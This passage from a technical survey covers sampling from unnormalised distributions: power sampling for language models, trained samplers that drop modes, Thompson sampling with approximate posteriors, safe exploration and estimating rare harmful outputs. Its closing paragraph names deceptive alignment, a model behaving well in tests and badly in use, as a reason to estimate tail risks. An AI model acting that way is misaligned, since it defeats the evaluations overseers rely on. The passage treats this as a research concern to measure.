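| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, maths | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, programming | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Low-temperature decoding alone accounts for most of the gain over ordinary sampling, without extra computation. Power sampling adds 3 to 15 percentage points. Its answers are also more varied than GRPO's. When a maths problem counted as solved if any of several answers was right, power sampling beat GRPO whenever more than one answer was allowed, and with many answers it matched the original model.

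The expected number of tokens is N·T/(4B) times that of ordinary generation, where N is the number of steps per block, T the length of the answer and B the block size. For maths answers averaging 679 tokens, the multiplier is 8.84. It grows with length, so an answer ten times as long would need 88 times as many tokens as ordinary generation. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, attribute much of this extra generation to choosing positions uniformly, because most tokens are nearly certain and rewriting from them changes little. Their approximate sampler concentrates on the few positions where the next token is uncertain.

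Accuracy stopped improving after about ten steps per block, but this doesn't show that the chain had reached the power distribution. In *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that the original implementation could not reach it because of an error that good benchmark scores had not revealed. A rewrite could end early and shorten the text, but later rewrites stopped at the new length, so the text could never become longer again. In a two-token example they worked out exactly, the total variation distance from the target settles at 0.5 with the error, but falls below 0.01 after ten steps once the error is fixed.

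Theodoropoulos and colleagues also added parallel tempering, running chains at different values of α instead of different temperatures. Swaps between chains use only log probabilities the model has already computed. On Qwen3.5-9B, a stronger and more recent model, single-chain power sampling lowered accuracy from 82.4% to 77.6% on a set of science questions and from 82.3% to 78.7% on competition maths. With parallel tempering, accuracy was 85.9% on the science questions and 93.3% on the maths.

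Part of that gain comes from extra computation. With the same number of generated tokens on the older Qwen3-8B, a single chain with the repair scored 75.3% on competition maths and the tempered version scored 78.3%, a difference of about two problems in 60. The tempered version did better on all four benchmarks in that comparison, so the swaps seem to help. Running four chains in parallel took almost no extra time per update but used 3.7 times the peak memory for stored context.

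Sequential Monte Carlo can also target the power distribution. In the same tests, it scored 61.7% on competition maths with Qwen3-4B, compared with 70.7% for ordinary sampling. Repeated copying may partly explain the lower score because it reduces variety, and an early mistake in these long answers is hard to undo.

### Trained samplers

Every method so far pays for each new sample with more computation. A trained sampler pays in advance: a generator q learns to produce outcomes with the right frequencies, and afterwards each sample is cheap. The standard loss is the average over q's own samples of

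E(x) + log q(x)

This equals the KL divergence from q to the target, minus log Z. Because log Z does not depend on q, minimising the objective also minimises the divergence, without computing Z. The first term favours low-energy samples and the second favours variety among them.

For continuous outcomes, training can use the gradient of the energy. For discrete ones, it can use only the energy's values, which makes the updates noisy. Liu, Ramadge and Adams (2024) point out in *Generative Marginalization Models* that a generator that can fill in D variables in any order needs D passes through the network to compute log q for one outcome. They instead train a network to estimate the probability of any subset of variables directly, so a single pass can estimate log q or any marginal.

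Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) build an outcome step by step and learn to reach each one with probability proportional to exp(−E). One common loss, trajectory balance, is the square of

log Z_θ + Σ log P_F − Σ log P_B + E(x)

where Z_θ is a learned estimate of the partition function, P_F the probability of each step taken, and P_B the probability of each step in reverse. P_B is 1 if there is only one way to build each outcome. The loss uses only energy values, so it also works for discrete outcomes.

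Diffusion samplers turn noise into an outcome through many small steps. Havens, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Adjoint Sampling*, reduce the cost of training one:

1. Run the current sampler to get a batch of outcomes.
2. Compute the gradient of the energy once for each outcome, and store both.
3. Pick a stored outcome, use a formula to draw an intermediate point on a path to it, and train the network to push from there in the direction that the stored gradient favours.
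4. Repeat step 3 many times before returning to step 1.

Adjoint Sampling makes about 500 training updates per energy evaluation, whereas iDEM, the leading earlier method, needs 512 evaluations per update. In a simulated cluster of 55 particles, the energies of Adjoint Sampling's samples were also closer to the correct distribution (a distance of 58, compared with 94 for iDEM), though both figures varied considerably between runs.

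### Why trained samplers drop modes

The depot example from the discussion of satisfiability shows the problem. Four assignments obey the rules, each with energy 0, so Z is 4. Suppose a GFlowNet produces only two of them, each with probability ½, and has learned Z_θ = 2. The loss on each is (log 2 + log ½ + 0)² = 0, so further training on its own samples won't change the network, even though half of the solutions are missing. The loss on a third solution would be very large, because the network gives it almost no probability. GFlowNets can learn from solutions supplied from outside, but someone has to find those solutions first.

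A missing mode raises the KL loss, but the engineer can't detect the increase because the minimum loss, −log Z, is unknown. For example, a sampler that perfectly reproduces the open-bridge days and omits the closed ones has a loss log 2, or 0.69, above the minimum. The updates don't reveal the missing mode either, because no sample lands on a closed day. *Proximal Diffusion Neural Sampler* (2025) describes how the problem gets worse during training if the sampler captures only a few modes at first, because the loss reinforces those modes.

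A sampler can lose modes during training even if its initial samples cover all of them. In *No Trick, No Treat*, He, Du and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion samplers on a two-dimensional mixture of 40 Gaussians, with initial samples that already covered all 40. Most successful samplers build the energy's gradient into the network, so that early training resembles Langevin dynamics. In DDS, one of the samplers tested, removing the gradient term raised the discrepancy between the samples and the target (0 is perfect) from 0.07 to 1.5 with the KL loss and from 0.05 to 4.4 with trajectory balance. Giving the network the energy's value instead of its gradient didn't help.

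He and colleagues also compared trained samplers with a simple alternative, which runs parallel tempering and then trains an ordinary diffusion model on the resulting samples. Almost all the trained samplers needed several orders of magnitude more energy evaluations than this alternative did. *Progressive Tempering Sampler with Diffusion* (2025) also reports that existing samplers are much less efficient than the alternative, and combines the two approaches. In *Continuously Tempered Diffusion Samplers*, Erives, Jing and colleagues (2025) also use higher temperatures to help a sampler explore during training.

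For a single energy, then, parallel tempering is the better first choice. But a planner has a different distribution of outcomes for each state and action it considers. One trained sampler that takes the state and action as inputs could handle them all, while parallel tempering would have to start again for each. Havens and colleagues tested this kind of reuse in chemistry, with one network that generates stable shapes for many molecules. The version that works with bond rotations found 85% of the known shapes in one test set and 73% in another, compared with 73% and 64% for a standard chemistry program. The test didn't measure whether the shapes appeared with the right frequencies.

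### Checking the samples

ESS is the most common check, but it does not detect missing modes. In *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, Xu (2026) built a sampler that exactly reproduces one of eight Gaussian modes. Its ESS was 99% of the number of samples, though it missed 87% of the target's probability. Trained samplers that covered two of the eight modes scored between 91% and 97%. The weights are nearly equal because the sampler fits the part of the target it covers. As *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation* (2026) also notes, a mode that is absent from the samples cannot lower the ESS.

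The ESS does fall when a sampler reaches every mode but in the wrong proportions. In one of Xu's tests, a sampler with 64% of the probability in the wrong modes had an ESS of 0.14. Comparing partition functions instead detects missing modes, which the ESS can miss. If a sampler covers only part of the target, the average of its importance weights estimates only that part of Z, so it differs from an independent estimate of Z. The two estimates agree whenever the sampler reaches every mode, even if the proportions are wrong.

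Both failures occur in practice. Xu trained the same kind of diffusion sampler on a target with 32 modes. With one setting, the sampler reached a single mode and missed 57% of the probability. With another, it reached all 32 but put 56% of the probability in the wrong ones. ESS was unavailable for both because these samplers don't provide the probability of their samples.

For chains, the standard check is to start several from widely dispersed points and compare them. The statistic R̂ is roughly

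R̂ = √(1 + B/W)

where B is the variance of the chains' averages and W the average variance within a chain. A value close to 1 means that the chains agree. If two chains average −3 on some feature and two average 3, each with a variance of 1, R̂ is 3.6. This would expose the bridge problem, provided that at least one chain starts on each side. If only 5% of starting points lead to closed days, ten chains miss them 60% of the time, and it takes 90 chains to reduce that to 1%. Disagreement also doesn't reveal the correct proportions, because the number of chains in each mode depends on where they started.

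Xu's own check searches for modes directly by running an optimiser from many scattered points. It estimates each mode's probability from its depth and curvature, then adds up the sampler's shortfalls across the modes. On three 16-dimensional targets, it estimated the missing probability to within 2 percentage points on average, using 2.7% of the computation needed to train the sampler. The check also reports whether the search seems complete. It seemed complete in 16 of 60 runs, and the estimates in 15 of those were accurate to within about one percentage point.

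The check needs second derivatives, so it doesn't apply to text, and it would take more computation than training once a problem reaches around 700 to 1,000 dimensions. It can also miss modes that few of the starting points lead to. On a cluster of 13 atoms at moderate temperatures, the modes found by 500 searches held only 3% to 4% of the probability held by the modes found in the full set of searches. Xu proves that no method can rule out a missing mode after finitely many evaluations, because a low-energy region could always lie away from every point tested.

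Comparing a sampler's frequencies with the exact probabilities on a small, fully enumerated instance reveals missing modes, and would have caught the truncation fault in power sampling. Even a perfect sampler will show some difference. With 1,024 equally likely outcomes and 100,000 independent draws, the total variation distance will be about 0.04.

A test on a small version of the problem may not catch trapping, because barriers often grow with the size of the problem. If the barrier is 2 in the small version and 10 in the real one, the chain crosses about once in 7 tries during the test and once in 22,000 afterwards. Measuring the crossing rate at several sizes can reveal the trend. The sampler can also be tested on a large artificial target with a known answer. Xu's 32-mode target is a sum of separate one-dimensional energies, so its mode probabilities are easy to compute exactly. Rotating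 and stretching the target hides that structure from the sampler. On the rotated version, the best sequential Monte Carlo estimate of the missing probability was off by 11 percentage points, even with 2.8 times the computation used to train the sampler.

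## Exploring when beliefs are known only up to a constant

A bad sampler gives a planner wrong estimates, which later data may correct. If an agent also uses the samples to choose what to try next, the sampler determines which data the agent collects, so an error can last indefinitely.

### Acting on one hypothesis at a time

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, repeats three steps:

1. Draw one hypothesis from the posterior.
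2. Take the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
3. Observe the result and update the posterior.

The agent therefore chooses each option with the posterior probability that it is the best. Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) extends this to tasks with many steps. Each hypothesis is a complete model of the environment. The agent draws one from the posterior at the start of each episode, computes the best policy for it, and follows that policy until the episode ends.

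Keeping the same hypothesis for a whole episode helps when a reward is far away. In one version of a test called N-chain, the agent must move right 98 times within 109 steps to reach the large reward. Random moves almost never reach it, but an agent that has sampled the hypothesis "the reward is on the right" keeps moving right until it reaches the reward.

Only the first step, drawing a hypothesis from the posterior, needs a generator. Prior times likelihood only gives each hypothesis a weight, and the agent can't draw from the posterior if there are too many weights to add up. It can still search for the hypothesis with the highest weight, but if it always acts on that one, it never tests the others.

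Theorists measure exploration by regret, the total reward lost compared with always acting optimally. If regret grows linearly, the agent never stops making mistakes that lose reward. Goo and Hong (2026) proved in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* that exact PSRL has the best possible worst-case growth rate. Up to logarithmic factors and a smaller term, its regret grows as √(SAH³K) for S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps, so quadrupling the number of episodes roughly doubles the regret. This holds for any prior, including one in which a trip on one road changes beliefs about another.

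The proof starts from an identity that earlier work also used. Let M be the true model, M′ the sampled one, and V(π, M) the value of policy π in model M. Given the data, M and M′ have the same distribution, so the best achievable value is the same in both on average. If π′ is the best policy for M′, it follows that

expected loss = E[V(π′, M′) − V(π′, M)]

On average, the agent's loss equals the amount by which the sampled model overestimates the value of the plan made with it. Carrying out the plan then produces data about where the model was wrong. But this equality requires exact samples, which Goo and Hong acknowledge may be difficult to obtain for a general prior.

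### The road not tried

Suppose the courier arrives on time on 50% of trips by the usual road. The posterior gives 5% probability to the theory that the on-time rate on an untried road is 70%, and 95% to the theory that it is 30%.

At first, an exact Thompson sampler takes the new road on one trip in 20. An on-time trip raises the odds of the favourable theory from 1:19 to about 1:8, and a late one lowers them by the same factor. Over 10,000 trips, the courier loses fewer than 8 on-time deliveries on average, counting both trips wasted on a bad new road and missed chances to use a good one.

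A sampler that drops the 5% mode never takes the new road. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 on-time deliveries per trip, or 100 after 10,000 trips. If the new road is better, the loss is 2,000. Trips on the usual road provide no evidence about the new one, so the posterior probability that the new road is better stays at 5%. The courier's predictions also look perfect, because half the trips are on time, as the sampler predicts.

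### Which errors are tolerable

*Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) studies samplers whose error, measured by α-divergences, stays below a constant in every round. The α-divergences include the KL divergence in both directions. Bounding the KL divergence in either direction is not enough to prevent linear regret, even if the constant is small.

| Divergence below a constant | What the sampler can still do | Forced exploration guarantees a repair |
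|---|---|---|
| KL(posterior, sampler) | Over-explore: choose a worse option at a fixed rate forever | No |
| KL(sampler, posterior) | Under-explore: never choose the best option | Yes |

For the first row, Phan and colleagues construct a sampler that divides the probability of the best option by r and gives the rest to a worse one. The divergence is at most log r, and the sampler chooses the worse option at least 1 − 1/r of the time. With a divergence of 0.01, it can choose the worse road on 1% of trips even when the posterior is almost certain.

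The courier's sampler belongs in the second row. Its KL(sampler, posterior) is log(1/0.95), or about 0.05, because this divergence averages only over hypotheses the sampler produces. A planner tends to explore too little when its approximation is too narrow and too much when the approximation is too wide. *Priors Matter* (2025) describes the same effect over time, when an approximate posterior contracts too fast or too slowly.

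Forced exploration means choosing an option at random with probability p_t in round t. This probability must fall to zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all rounds is infinite. The agent then keeps trying every option, and under standard assumptions the posterior concentrates on the best one. If KL(sampler, posterior) is bounded, even by a large number, the sampler must also concentrate on that option, because putting much probability on an option the posterior has nearly ruled out would make the divergence very large.

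In simulations with 50 options, forced exploration lowered the regret of a five-model ensemble and of mean-field variational inference, which approximates the posterior with a distribution whose variables are independent. In a test with two options, forced exploration didn't help a sampler whose standard deviation was 4.5 times the correct value.

The rate matters in practice. A probability of 1/t satisfies the theorem, but over 10,000 trips it gives the courier only about five forced trips on the new road. A probability of 1/√t gives about 100, and if the new road is worse, about 20 fewer deliveries arrive on time. The sampler must also respond to the results. If it can never produce the theory that the new road is better, its divergence grows without limit as favourable evidence accumulates, and the guarantee no longer applies.

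In linear bandits, an option's expected reward is a linear function of its features. Thompson sampling doesn't need forced exploration in this setting under a stronger condition, that two different α-divergences between the approximate and exact posteriors are both bounded. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2024) show in *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* that its regret bound then grows at the usual rate, with larger constants.

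### Langevin samplers that improve with data

A sampler can also reduce its error as the agent learns. Jorge, Dimitrakakis and Basu (2024), in *Isoperimetry is All We Need*, prove that a KL error of ε, in either direction, adds regret of order √ε to an episode. If the error in episode l is at most proportional to 1/l, the extra regret over L episodes is proportional to

1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√L ≈ 2√L

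which grows no faster than the regret of exact PSRL. Their algorithm, LaPSRL, computes the permitted error before each episode and runs Langevin dynamics for long enough to meet it.

Earlier guarantees for Langevin methods mostly assumed linear problems or log-concave posteriors, which have a single mode. LaPSRL's guarantee instead needs the posterior to satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality, which can hold even when there are several modes. The inequality ensures that Langevin dynamics converges at a rate that depends on a constant, but this constant can be tiny. If a bounded term that varies by 10 separates a log-concave posterior into modes, the guaranteed constant can shrink by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the computation grows with the inverse square of the constant. The theorem therefore covers posteriors with high barriers between modes, but crossing those barriers may still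 be impractical.

Jorge and colleagues tested LaPSRL on a two-option bandit and two control tasks. On Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, it learned faster than PSRL with exact samples, though the two methods used different priors. On Reacher, where the hypotheses were neural networks, it learned much faster than TD3, a standard method. Those networks may not satisfy the inequality, so the Reacher result supports the algorithm but not the theorem.

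Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective*, use just one update per reward. For the chosen option, with current estimate θ and new reward X, the update is

ω = θ + h∇log p(X | θ) + √(2h) · ξ, then θ ← (1 − γ)θ + γω

where h is a fixed step size, ξ is Gaussian noise, and the weight γ shrinks roughly as 1/n after n trials of that option. To choose an option, the agent adds fresh noise to each estimate, with variance proportional to 1/n, and picks the highest predicted reward. Regret grows at most as √(KT) for K options and T rounds, up to logarithmic factors, and the agent doesn't need to store past rewards.

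This method tracks one estimate and adds Gaussian noise around it instead of trying to reproduce the posterior's shape. This is reasonable under the theorem's assumption of strong log-concavity, but it can't represent two separate theories. In experiments with 10 and 50 options, the method had lower regret than well-known alternatives when Gaussian rewards differed by only 0.1. Regret was nearly linear under some settings, including too little noise and too few warm-up trials. About 20 warm-up trials per option worked well, or 1,000 forced trials for 50 options.

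For longer tasks, *Provable and Practical* (Ishfaq, Lan and colleagues, 2023) applies Langevin updates to the value function rather than to a model of the environment. Its regret bound holds for environments that are linear in known features, but the probability that the bound fails can't be set below about 12%. Keeping several samples and using the most optimistic one removes that limit.

On N-chain, the deep-learning version maintained high returns with up to 100 states, while the rival methods got worse. On eight hard Atari games, it was competitive with seven other methods and clearly ahead on two of the games. But the theory requires many updates between episodes, and the Atari version made one at a time. These results therefore support the claim that noisy updates help exploration more strongly than the claim that the networks are posterior samples.

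### Ensembles and randomised priors

An ensemble replaces the sampler with a fixed set of models. Each model trains on data with different random noise added, and the agent acts on one member chosen at random. Drawing a hypothesis takes almost no computation, but each additional member requires more computation to train. A small ensemble also easily misses unlikely theories. Even ten exact draws from the courier's posterior would usually miss the theory with 5% probability, just as ten chains usually miss a mode reached from only 5% of starting points.

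Adding noise to the data makes ensemble members disagree about roads they have data on, but they may still all make the same default prediction about an untried road. Randomised priors address this by adding a different fixed random network to each member's output. The rest of each member learns to cancel its random network where there is data, but the members continue to disagree elsewhere. The size of the random outputs acts as the prior. If these outputs are too small, no member will rate the untried road above the usual one.

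Theory and experiment both suggest caution about plain ensembles. Phan and colleagues discuss an ensemble whose size grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Its error is bounded only in the direction that permits under-exploration, so the ensemble needs forced exploration to guarantee sublinear regret. Ishfaq and colleagues ran N-chain tests in which Bootstrapped DQN, an ensemble method, was among the fastest to deteriorate. They didn't test randomised priors.

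*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes a version of PSRL for language agents that replaces the posterior with an even looser substitute, a written summary of what the agent knows and doesn't know. In experiments, the agent still explored efficiently, but a language model isn't guaranteed to propose hypotheses in proportion to their probability.

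### Optimism without samples

Instead of sampling, an agent can give uncertain options the benefit of the doubt. The classic upper-confidence rule chooses the option with the highest

average reward + √(2 log t / n)

where n is the number of times the agent has tried it by round t. This needs no posterior, but it also ignores prior knowledge. If the new road is on time on only 30% of trips, its total stays above the usual road's known 0.5 until the courier has tried it about 460 times in 10,000 trips. That costs 92 on-time deliveries in the case that the posterior considers 95% likely.

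A Bayesian version ranks options by a high quantile of the posterior. The courier ignores the new road if the rule uses the 90% quantile, which is 0.3 for that road, but tries it if the rule uses the 96% quantile, which is 0.7. For linear bandits with exact inference, Huang, Lam and Zhang prove a better regret bound for this rule than for Thompson sampling. But computing a quantile requires samples or the normalising constant, so the rule doesn't suit a posterior that can only be scored.

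Another form of optimism does work with scores alone. The agent searches for the hypothesis h that maximises

log(prior × likelihood of h) + α · V(h)

where V(h) is the value of the best plan if h is true and α sets the degree of optimism. The normalising constant shifts every total equally, so it drops out. In the courier's case, the favourable theory is 19 times less likely, which lowers its total by log 19 = 2.94, and it promises 0.2 more per trip. The courier tries the new road if α is above 14.7. Each late trip there lowers the total by another 0.85.

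Optimistic exploration replaces a hard sampling problem with a hard search, because the agent must find the best plan for every candidate hypothesis. When Ishfaq and colleagues compared regret bounds, the algorithm with the best bound was optimistic, and it was the only one they classed as computationally intractable. Simpler bonuses can also require heavy computation in deep learning. One standard bonus depends on the covariance of the features of all past data, which the agent must recompute whenever the network changes those features.

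When people train language models on human preferences, V can take a convenient form. As *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) explains, many methods explore only through the randomness of the current policy. Newer ones add V to the objective for fitting the reward. If the policy π is the tilted version of a reference model π₀, then V is λ log Z, averaged over prompts. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) avoids computing Z directly by rearranging the tilted distribution:

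r(x) = λ log(π(x)/π₀(x)) + λ log Z

Preferences reveal only differences between the rewards of answers to the same prompt, so one can set the average reward over some calibration distribution of answers to zero. Averaging both sides over that distribution gives

λ log Z = −λ · average of log(π(x)/π₀(x))

The bonus therefore makes the policy less likely to give the calibration answers and more likely to give others. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the resulting loop, which samples two answers to a new prompt, collects a preference between them, and retrains the policy with the bonus. Dai and Du add that reversing the bonus's sign makes the method pessimistic, which suits learning from a fixed dataset.

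The rearrangement works because a language model can compute the probability of its own answers. Log Z remains intractable for an energy-based policy over continuous actions because the policy can't compute the probability of its actions. The bonus also deliberately overrates uncertain answers, which is reasonable only if someone will judge them before they can cause harm.

### When a trial can do irreversible harm

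The guarantee for forced exploration depends on trying every option repeatedly, including those that could wreck the van. If the new road has a 1% chance of a collision per trip, the roughly 100 forced trips above carry a 63% chance of at least one collision.

Exact Thompson sampling can be just as dangerous. Suppose the posterior gives 5% to a bridge being sound and saving two minutes, and 95% to it collapsing under the van. The courier will draw the favourable theory on one trip in 20 and drive across, because the method plans using only the theory it draws. An optimistic agent may cross on the first trip. Regret bounds do not capture this risk. In Goo and Hong's setting, each episode starts afresh and can lose at most H, whereas a collapsed bridge ends all later episodes too.

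Safe-exploration methods restrict what the agent may try. One approach starts from actions known to be safe and expands outward. Suppose a van takes a corner at 30 km/h with a measured safety margin of at least 0.15, and each extra km/h reduces the margin by at most 0.02. Any speed up to 37 km/h is then safe to test, and a new measurement there may justify going faster. This approach requires a safe starting point, a warning sign measurable before harm occurs, and a reliable limit on how quickly danger increases. It also can't reach a safe option that lies beyond unsafe ones.

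In another approach, the agent checks before each action that a known backup policy could still bring the system to safety. This allows bolder trials, but the check is only as good as the model that predicts the recovery. When losses are tolerable, an agent can keep an exploration budget. If the courier must keep at least 95% of the usual road's expected on-time deliveries, 1,000 ordinary trips allow about 50 experimental ones, even if all of them are late. Such a budget does not protect against a single catastrophe. The courier should learn about the bridge without crossing it, from an engineer's inspection or records of other vehicles.

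Constrained methods let the agent explore only policies whose estimated harm is below a limit. Missing a mode is much more dangerous here than in ordinary exploration. If the sampler misses the hypothesis that a bridge is weak, the estimated harm of crossing is zero and the constraint permits it. With scores alone, the agent can instead search for harmful hypotheses and refuse any action for which it finds one at least, say, a hundredth as probable as the best hypothesis.

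## Estimating the probability of harm

A planner that refuses risky trips needs to know how likely each action is to cause harm. For a transition energy, this probability is a ratio of two sums:

P(harm | s, a) = Z_harm(s, a) / Z(s, a)

Z(s, a) is the sum of exp(−E) over every possible next state, and Z_harm(s, a) is the same sum over only the harmful ones. The probability of harm is Z_harm(s, a)/Z(s, a). On the courier's main road, this is 0.01/10.01, so the risk of a collision is about 0.1%. On the shortcut, the risk is 20/100, or 20%.

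Any constant added to all of an action's energies cancels in this ratio, so the risks of two actions are comparable even though their raw weights are not. But a realistic model has far too many terms to sum.

### Why a threshold on the score is not enough

The planner can't simply accept any action whose harmful outcomes all have poor scores, because many unlikely harms can add up to a high probability of harm. Suppose the main road has 1,000 kinds of collision, each with a weight of 0.01, which makes each kind 900 times less likely than an on-time trip. Together they have a weight of 10, the same as the on-time and late trips combined, so half of all trips end in a collision.

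Judging an action by its most likely outcome can be just as misleading. Suppose each of 100 deliveries has a 10% chance of being late. The most likely single record is 100 on-time deliveries, but its probability is only about 1 in 38,000. Any particular record with ten late deliveries is 3.5 billion times less likely than the perfect one, but there are so many such records that the company should expect about ten late deliveries.

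The same effect undermines the use of scores as novelty alarms, which stop a system when an input looks unlike its training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a normalizing flow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of animals and vehicles, and then used it to score photos of house numbers. The house numbers took 2.39 bits per dimension and new photos of animals and vehicles took 3.46, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Over an image's 3,072 dimensions, this difference makes the likelihood of the house numbers about 2^3,300 times higher. Two other kinds of generative model also gave the house numbers higher likelihoods.

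Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect to the averages and variances of the two sets of images. The images of house numbers vary less around a similar average, so they lie near the peak of the model's density. Like the perfect delivery record, that region scores well but contains little of the total probability.

Flagging both unusually high and unusually low scores would catch many of the house numbers. It would miss unfamiliar inputs that score like the training data, and a planner's search tends to produce these. Novelty scores did little better than guessing on the optimised plans that Tian and colleagues tested. Novelty is also different from harm, because a predicted collision will look familiar if the training data include collisions.

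### What harmless samples show

Suppose the courier company does have a generator that draws independent trips in the right proportions. If the collision rate is 0.1%, a test of 1,000 trips contains no collision 37% of the time. After n trips without a collision, the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n. So 3,000 collision-free trips show only that the rate is probably below 0.1%, which could still mean ten collisions in the next 10,000 trips. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million collision-free trips.

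Measuring a rate takes more samples than detecting that it is above zero. If 0.1% of trips involve a collision, 3,000 trips have a 95% chance of including at least one, but measuring the rate to within a tenth of its value takes about 100,000. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), which studies how often models reproduce their training text, also finds that reliable estimates take orders of magnitude more samples than detection.

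The 3/n rule fails if the samples come from the wrong distribution. If the sampler has dropped the harmful mode, the estimated risk stays at zero however long it runs. The calculated upper limit still shrinks with each sample, so the company grows more confident in a wrong estimate.

### Estimating the two sums

Without a generator, one can estimate Z and Z_harm separately. Annealed importance sampling does this by moving in small steps from an easy distribution, whose sum Z₁ is known, to the target. The distributions in between usually have weights

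f₁(x)^(1−β) · f(x)^β

where f₁ gives the weights of the easy distribution, f gives those of the target, and β rises from 0 to 1. One run works as follows:

1. Draw x from the easy distribution and set w = Z₁.
2. Multiply w by the ratio of x's weight in the next distribution to its weight in the current one.
3. Move x with a few Metropolis–Hastings or similar steps that target the next distribution.
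4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until reaching the target. The last multiplication completes w.

The average of w over many runs is an unbiased estimate of Z. For the main road, let the easy distribution give each of the three outcomes a weight of 1, so Z₁ is 3. If we jump directly to the target, w is 27, 3 or 0.03, each a third of the time. These average 10.01, which equals Z, but two runs in three give an estimate that is too low. The average of log w is 0.30, while log Z is 2.30. Adding one distribution halfway, with weights 3, 1 and 0.1, raises the average of log w to 1.45 if the moves in step 3 mix perfectly.

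This tendency to underestimate log Z is general. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, give two reasons. First, the average of log w is never higher than the logarithm of w's average, which is log Z. Second, because w is never negative and averages Z, it can exceed 20 times Z in at most 5% of runs. Underestimates have no such limit, so an unbiased method may return a value far too low in almost every run and still average Z because of an enormous value too rare to be observed.

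Bidirectional Monte Carlo adds an upper bound by also running the procedure backwards. The backward run starts from an exact sample of the target and moves towards the easy distribution, which gives an unbiased estimate of 1/Z. The reciprocal of this estimate tends to be above Z. The two bounds converge with enough intermediate steps.

The upper bound is guaranteed only with an exact sample from a distribution that nobody can sample directly. For posteriors, Grosse and colleagues get one by drawing a hypothesis from the prior and generating data from it. The hypothesis is then an exact sample from the posterior given those data. This works well for testing an estimator on artificial problems, but they knew of no way to get accurate upper bounds on real data. With approximate samples, a missed mode can push the supposed upper bound below the true value.

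They consider an error of a few nats in log Z unimportant. That is reasonable for comparing statistical models but not for a safety check, because three nats is a factor of 20, enough to turn the main road's 0.1% risk into 2%.

### Which errors are dangerous

A cautious estimate of risk needs an upper bound on the numerator and a lower bound on the denominator:

P(harm | s, a) ≤ (upper bound on Z_harm) / (lower bound on Z)

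The lower bound on Z is easier to establish, because finding some of the probability is enough. An upper bound on Z_harm requires showing that no other harmful outcomes have substantial weight, and a search that has scored only some of the outcomes can't rule out that it missed a mode.

Missed modes can therefore raise or lower the estimated risk, depending on what they contain. If the estimate for the main road leaves out late arrivals, the estimated risk rises from 0.10% to 0.11%. If it leaves out on-time arrivals, the estimated risk rises to 1%, and the courier may refuse a safe road. If it leaves out collisions, the estimated risk is zero. Using annealed importance sampling for both sums doesn't solve the problem, because it tends to underestimate Z_harm too, especially when harmful outcomes are scattered and hard to reach.

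Multiplying the number of harmful outcomes by the highest weight any of them could have gives an upper bound on Z_harm. This bound is useful when there are few harmful outcomes or the energy function has a simple structure. For a model of video frames, it will almost certainly exceed Z and therefore not constrain the probability of harm.

### Reaching rare events in stages

Multilevel splitting avoids both sums by breaking a rare event into more common stages. Suppose the van passes within two metres of another vehicle on one trip in ten. One in ten of those trips comes within one metre, and one in ten of those ends in a collision. Multiplying the three fractions gives a collision probability of 0.1%. The method starts with a population of sampled trips, keeps those that reach the first stage, copies them, and varies the copies with Metropolis–Hastings moves that keep them in that stage.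 It then repeats this for the next stage.

With 1,000 independent trips per stage, the typical error is about 16%. Sampling the same total of 3,000 trips directly would produce about three collisions and an error of 58%. The advantage grows as the event becomes rarer. Nine such stages can estimate a probability of one in a billion from 9,000 trips, with an error of about 28%.

Splitting suits a score-only model because its moves need only ratios of weights. It still needs a fair sample of trips to start from and a measure of how close each trip comes to harm. Distance to the nearest vehicle does not show whether a bridge is about to collapse, so a search guided by that distance could miss the danger.

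### Rare failures of language models

The risk of a harmful answer is the total probability of the harmful answers divided by the total for all answers. A language model's probabilities already add up to 1, so only the first total has to be estimated. This makes language models an easier test case.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) is an early statement of the problem. Wu and Hilton studied how often three small transformers, given random prompts, would have a particular token as their top choice. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and establishing them took about 4 billion samples per model and prompt distribution. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs of the model.

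Their best methods used importance sampling. One tilts the distribution of prompts towards those that favour the target token, draws from it with Metropolis–Hastings, and reweights the results. Activation extrapolation instead splits the model's internal activations into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and recombines them, so it doesn't have to find a prompt that triggers the token. Recombining n real samples gives n² artificial ones, enough to estimate probabilities of one in a billion.

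Importance sampling was more accurate in these tests, but it must find examples of the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. It is infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen hash, but easy to estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* makes a similar case for methods that don't rely on concrete inputs. A particular concern is deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in tests and badly in use.

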